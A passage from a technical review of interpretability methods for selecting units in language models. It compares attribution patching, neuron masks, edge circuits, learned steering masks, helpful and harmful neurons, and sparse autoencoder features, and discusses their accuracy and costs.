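The gradient measures the effect of a very small change, but a swap can be large. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the estimates with the effects of real swaps in a small model that completes Python documentation. They scored the connections between components rather than the components themselves. The estimates were only weakly related to the real effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large. Averaged over three tasks, the method still recovered previously identified circuits better than an automated search based on real swaps. The estimates may therefore be good enough for ranking even when their sizes are wrong.

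Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way later layers respond to the swap. The nonlinear function at the unit itself was a poor guide, and a correction based on it made the estimates worse. They instead add a second term that measures how the gradient changes along the way. For a single number with difference $\delta$, gradient $g$ and curvature $H$, the corrected estimate is

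$$\text{effect} \approx g\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}H\delta^2$$

If unit F has a curvature of −0.6, its estimated effect falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The size of the correction divided by the first estimate, here 0.6, indicates how reliable that estimate is. A ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The correction requires one more backward pass for each corrected unit, so Zhang and Wang suggest first scoring every unit without it, then correcting only the doubtful scores. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that divides the swap into five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

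Attention can also hide a unit's effect from the gradient. When a token receives almost none of a head's attention, a small change in its attention score hardly alters that share, so the gradient is close to zero. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), an attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. A real swap could change the score by that much. *AtP* (2024) finds many such false negatives among queries and keys, the vectors that determine attention. To avoid them, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and approximates only what follows, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together.

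The choice of $L$ can also cause failure. Syed and colleagues explain that if $L$ measures how far the output has moved from the intact model's output, it is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so all the gradients there, and therefore all the scores, are zero.

### Separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Han, Andreas and colleagues, reports the broadest test of this score on cognitive tasks. The researchers used 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. In one physical reasoning pair, a flashlight points at either charcoal, which absorbs the light, or a steel knife, which reflects it. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and kept only pairs for which a model answered both versions correctly.

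Each task's mask contained the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. Overlap, measured as the number of neurons in both masks divided by the number in at least one, averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With masks of 2,000 neurons, two tasks would share about 457 neurons within a domain and 117 across domains, while two random masks would share about two.

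Han and colleagues then tested the model on one task while ablating the neurons selected for another, replacing each neuron's activation with its value on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when both tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they weren't. The cross-domain tests are cross-task controls of the kind described earlier.

The 25.9-point average loss mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 tasks and so accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations. Nine of those tasks are arithmetic in slightly different formats. The loss was 32.0 points in formal reasoning, 20.4 in language, 16.0 in physical reasoning and 7.9 in social reasoning. Weighting the four domains equally gives an average of 19.1. The social reasoning result wasn't statistically significant, although the loss was about four times the 2.0-point loss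 in other domains for the same neurons.

The pattern holds at every threshold tested, but it weakens as the masks grow. In the table, the overlaps are averages over the six models. The losses are for Qwen2.5-32B alone, with each domain weighted equally.

| Share of neurons | Overlap within domain | Overlap across domains | Points lost within domain | Points lost across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
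| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The type of ablation matters more. The next table, also for Qwen2.5-32B, gives the loss on the mask's own domain and then on other domains.

| Mask's domain | Swapped activations | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
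| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Every method lowers accuracy more within the domain than outside it, but mean and zero ablation lower it much less than swapping activations does. A swapped activation comes from a problem with a different answer, so it pushes the model towards a wrong answer as well as removing the right information. Attribution patching also estimates the effect of this same swap, which gives the neurons it selects an advantage in the test. The smaller losses from mean and zero ablation are a better guide to how much the model depends on these neurons.

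Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so the masks might have overlapped for that reason alone. Han and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model that can do most of the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. GPT-2's masks separated the language tasks from the rest but barely separated the three kinds of reasoning. In the large models, grouping tasks by shared neurons also matched the four domains much better than grouping them by the similarity of their prompts. These results are good evidence that vocabulary is not the whole explanation. Prompt format may still matter, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, and some neurons may respond to it.

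### Whether the gradient explains the difference

Plain contrasts gave mixed results on reasoning in the ablation experiments. Studies that used gradients differ from the plain-contrast studies in almost everything else too, so the gradient may not explain their better results.

| | Localizer studies of reasoning | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units | hidden-state coordinates | MLP neurons |
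| Examples | two loosely matched sets | minimal pairs with different answers |
| Number of examples | 10 stories or about 100 sums per set | usually about 1,000 pairs per task |
| Ablation | zero | swapped activations |
| Test | separate benchmarks | other tasks in the same domain |

Any of these could account for part of the gap. The tests could contribute because a mask built from written-out sums should transfer more easily to sums in digits than to geometry. The models could also contribute, because several in the localizer studies scored close to chance before any ablation.

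For social reasoning, much of the apparent advantage disappears when the ablation method is the same. With zero ablation, which the localizer studies also used, ablating the selected neurons lowered Qwen2.5-32B's scores by only 1.5 points on other social tasks and 0.6 points on other domains. This difference of about a point is no larger than the small effects in the theory-of-mind experiments, though this mask is also a tenth of the size. The advantage seems to hold up better for formal reasoning, where the drops were 6.2 and 0.7 points, respectively.

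A fair comparison would change only the score and keep the model, pairs, neurons and ablation the same. Wu and colleagues came closest to this with their Chinese and English neurons, where ranking by activation worked about as well as ranking by effect. However, language identity is an easy case for activations, because a neuron active mainly on Chinese text is probably involved in processing Chinese. In arithmetic, a neuron can respond to a digit without contributing to the sum.

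### Circuits that recover most of the performance

Hanna and colleagues sized each circuit by how much of the task it could do without the rest of the model. Their units are mostly edges, the connections that carry one component's output to the input of a later one. They scored each edge with a more accurate form of attribution patching that averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs. They then looked for the smallest set of top-scoring edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance when every other edge carried activations from the alternative input:

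$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{L_{\text{circuit}} - L_{\text{alt}}}{L_{\text{intact}} - L_{\text{alt}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{alt}}$ is the model's score when all edges carry the alternative activations. If the intact model scores 4, the fully altered one −2 and the circuit 3.1, faithfulness is 5.1/6, or 85%. This threshold rule depends on how well the circuit performs, so circuit size varies by task. Subject-verb agreement needed 0.71% of the edges on average, while naming the colour of an object in a list needed 3.00%.

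The models had 2 to 8 billion parameters. The median overlap between circuits, measured as in the study by Han and colleagues, was only 15% for two tasks about the form of language, 11% for two tasks about reasoning or knowledge, and 11% for one task from each group. The circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming the country a capital belongs to overlapped by 43%, so closely related tasks share a lot.

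The two studies nearly agree on how much language tasks overlap with one another. Han and colleagues found an average overlap of 9.9%, compared with 15% in the circuits. The studies disagree on how much language tasks overlap with other tasks, which was only 1.0% in Han and colleagues' masks and 11% in the circuits.

The choice of unit may explain much of this disagreement. Han and colleagues found that the domains used mostly different neurons in the same middle and late layers. An edge between two MLPs includes all their neurons, so two tasks could share the edge even if they used entirely different neurons. Hanna and colleagues found that every MLP was in every circuit, and that most of the edges common to all tasks ran from one MLP to another. Removing this common part cut the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median overlap only from 11% to 10%, so the choice of unit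 isn't the whole explanation.

Circuits also have to contain everything a task needs, including parts that many tasks use, while a mask of the top 0.1% leaves most of those parts out. As the masks widen to 5%, the ratio of within-domain to across-domain overlap falls from 4.3 to 1.4, about the same as the ratio of 15% to 11% in the circuits. The match is partly coincidence, given how different the units are, but it suggests that a broader selection contains more parts that tasks share.

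Hanna and colleagues also tried finer units, the individual coordinates of each component's output. Overlap between circuits stayed low and didn't separate language from the other tasks. But these coordinates mix the contributions of thousands of MLP neurons, and the resulting circuits made up a much larger share of the model than the edge circuits did.

The two studies agree better when they test what the selected parts do. The functional similarity among language circuits, described earlier, is modest. A circuit recovered a median of 11% of the performance on another language task and at most 5% across the two groups. Overlap can miss this similarity because it counts all shared edges equally, though a few may matter far more.

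### Masks learned from behaviour

Another approach is to let training choose the mask. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, do this for steering with a method called CAS-BiPO. It adds a vector to the hidden state after one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(m \odot v)$$

The vector $v$ sets the direction of the change, the mask $m$ has one entry between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, and $\alpha$ is the strength. Each training example pairs a response that shows the target behaviour with one that doesn't. Gradient descent adjusts $v$ and $m$ together to make the first response more likely relative to the second, while a penalty on the sum of the mask's entries is meant to push unneeded entries to zero. A threshold then sets each entry to 0 or 1. Because the mask is learned from how the change affects the model's responses, a coordinate with a large activation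 difference is selected only if changing it helps.

The masked vectors worked almost as well as unmasked ones. Another language model scored the outputs from 1 to 4, and masking lowered the score for power-seeking from 2.94 to 2.87 and for wealth-seeking from 3.98 to 3.96. Doan and colleagues describe the masks as using 10 to 30% of the coordinates, but their measurements suggest the masks kept more. For power-seeking, they aimed to remove 70, 80 or 90% of the coordinates but removed 66 to 68% each time. For hallucination and resistance to jailbreaks, they removed only 55 to 57%.

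The penalty's formula may explain why the target made so little difference. Training switches at random between strengthening and weakening a behaviour, and the penalty changes sign with each switch. It discourages large masks during strengthening and encourages them during weakening, so on average it has little effect.

Doan and colleagues also report that a mask with 26.7% of the coordinates contained 94.3% of the steering-induced change at the next layer, while a random subset of the same size contained 51.2%. This is weak evidence that the mask selects the coordinates that matter. The method adds its vector only to the masked coordinates, and the hidden state carries that addition directly to the next layer, so most of the change should be in those coordinates whichever ones the mask selects. A better control would be to train a new direction for a random mask of the same size and compare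 the resulting behaviour.

Training can also find changes that the model doesn't normally make. *Whose Effect Is It?* compares learned interventions, which swap only part of the hidden state, with swaps of the whole state. The extra effects of the learned interventions came largely through changes in attention, whereas swapping the whole state kept 90% of its effect when attention was frozen. Those experiments used learned directions instead of masks, but the same could happen with any intervention that training selects for its effect. A learned mask is therefore good evidence that its units can change a behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model uses them to produce it.

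One can instead train a mask to find the smallest set of units that preserves a task when the activations of all other units are altered. That would test whether the units are sufficient for the task more directly than training a mask to steer the model. Hanna and colleagues mention such methods but prefer attribution scores because these estimate the effect of every edge, including those outside the circuit.

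### Helpful and harmful neurons

A mask based on absolute differences can't distinguish a neuron that supports the right answer from one that works against it, because it can mark both with a 1. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, separate the two with a method called NeuronLLM. It scores each neuron by how the probability of the correct option, relative to three wrong ones, changes as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its usual value. To estimate this change, it averages the gradient at 16 points along the way and multiplies the average by the activation. It labels the neurons with the highest scores helpful and those with the lowest harmful, and drops any that are helpful in some examples and harmful in others.

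This score uses no contrasting input, so it is a better match for zeroing or scaling a unit. Suppose the unit described earlier, whose activation is 10.5 after grammatical sentences and 9.5 after ungrammatical ones, has a gradient of 0.2 on the grammatical sentence.

| Intervention | Change in activation | Estimated effect on $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in the ungrammatical value | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Set to zero | −10.5 | −2.1 |
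| Double | +10.5 | +2.1 |

Attribution patching would give this unit a low score, although doubling its activation could have a large effect. SADI's rule multiplies an activation by $1+\delta$, so the estimated effect is $\delta$ times the activation times the gradient. If this product is positive, scaling up should help, whatever the signs of the activation and its mean difference. These estimates are less reliable for large changes, which is one reason to average the gradient over several points.

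NeuronLLM uses only five example questions per task, each with its options in three different orders so that a lucky guess counts for less. Li and colleagues then changed at most 100 neurons, either silencing the helpful ones and doubling the harmful ones, or doing the reverse. In Llama-2-7B, the first intervention cut accuracy by 51.4% of its original value, averaged over four tasks, and the second raised it by 16.7%. Changing only the helpful neurons gave a fall of 42.1% and a rise of 14.3%, while changing only the harmful ones gave a fall of 44.6% and a rise of 10.8%. The harmful neurons therefore matter nearly as much as the helpful ones, although changing both kinds has a smaller effect than the sum of the separate effects.

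The combined figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried different mixtures of helpful and harmful neurons and reported the best. For comparison, they also selected the neurons with the highest activations, and this had almost no effect. That result isn't evidence against activation differences, since a neuron can be highly active on every input. Some neurons helped one task and hurt another, so the labels "helpful" and "harmful" apply only to the task used to assign them.

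### Selecting features instead of units

All these scores are useful only if individual units are worth selecting. The features of a sparse autoencoder, introduced earlier, are alternative candidates, and each corresponds to a direction in the hidden state. If a distinction lies along one of these directions, a single feature can capture it even when the distinction is spread over thousands of coordinates.

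Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, select among these features by plain activation difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, they keep between 1,000 and 10,000 of 131,072 features, set the others to zero and convert the result back into hidden states. They compute an ordinary difference-of-means vector from these filtered states and add it to the model as usual. They also add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that part is not filtered.

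They tested six concepts, including refusal and sycophancy, with 50 prompts each. The success rate is the increase in the share of outputs that show the wanted behaviour. Averaging their results over the six concepts gives the following.

| Features kept | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No filter | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 23.3% |
| 2,000 | 21.7% |
| 5,000 | 19.0% |
| 10,000 | 23.0% |
| Best number for each concept | 25.7% |

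The gain depends mostly on choosing the number of features separately for each concept. With a fixed 1,000 features, the gain is 3.6 points, or 11 more successes in 300 prompts, and with 5,000 there is none. For refusal, every filtered vector did worse than the original. These results don't show a reliable improvement, though filtering may remove some noise.

Features are better candidates, but selecting them by activation difference still ignores their effect on the output. Attribution patching also works on features and estimates this effect from the gradient, although the autoencoder's nonlinear step is another source of error.

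### Costs, and when to use the plain difference

| Method | Data in the studies above | Gradients | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | about 150 pairs to steer, a few hundred for stable masks | none | none |
| Attribution patching | usually about 1,000 pairs per task | one backward pass per pair | none |
| Circuits at 85% | 500 pairs per task | several backward passes per pair, then tests of different sizes | none |
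| Helpful and harmful neurons | 5 questions in 3 orders | 16 steps per version | none |
| Learned mask (CAS-BiPO) | 320 to 700 examples | throughout training | about 2 GPU-hours per behaviour |
| Autoencoder features | positive and negative examples | none to select features | an autoencoder for the model and layer |

The data figures are the amounts each study used, which may be more than it needed. Gradients also take more memory than forward passes alone, because the computer has to store intermediate results for the backward pass. Hanna and colleagues stopped at 8 billion parameters because of memory and computing time. Scoring neurons takes fewer resources than scoring edges, though, and Han and colleagues did it in a model with 123 billion parameters.

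The pairs are also harder to build. Han and colleagues compared activations token by token, so they discarded pairs whose two versions had different numbers of tokens. They also needed a right answer to each version. Sentences and strings of non-words have no such answers, so the language localizer can't use attribution patching without a new task. A general writing style is also difficult, because no single next word makes a text formal or polite.

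The plain difference is a reasonable choice in those cases, and also when a researcher can read a model's activations but can't run a backward pass. It also makes sense as a first filter for steering, where the result on new questions matters more than why a unit was selected. If the aim is to find what the model depends on, and the pairs have clear answers, the information about the output is worth the small amount of compute needed for one backward pass per pair.

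Neither approximation is necessary when there are few enough units. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so patching each head separately on 100 pairs takes about 102,400 forward passes on short inputs. That is many more than attribution patching needs, but patching measures each head's effect directly. For the MLP neurons, a researcher could use attribution patching to choose the top 1,000, then patch those and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many important neurons the ranking missed.
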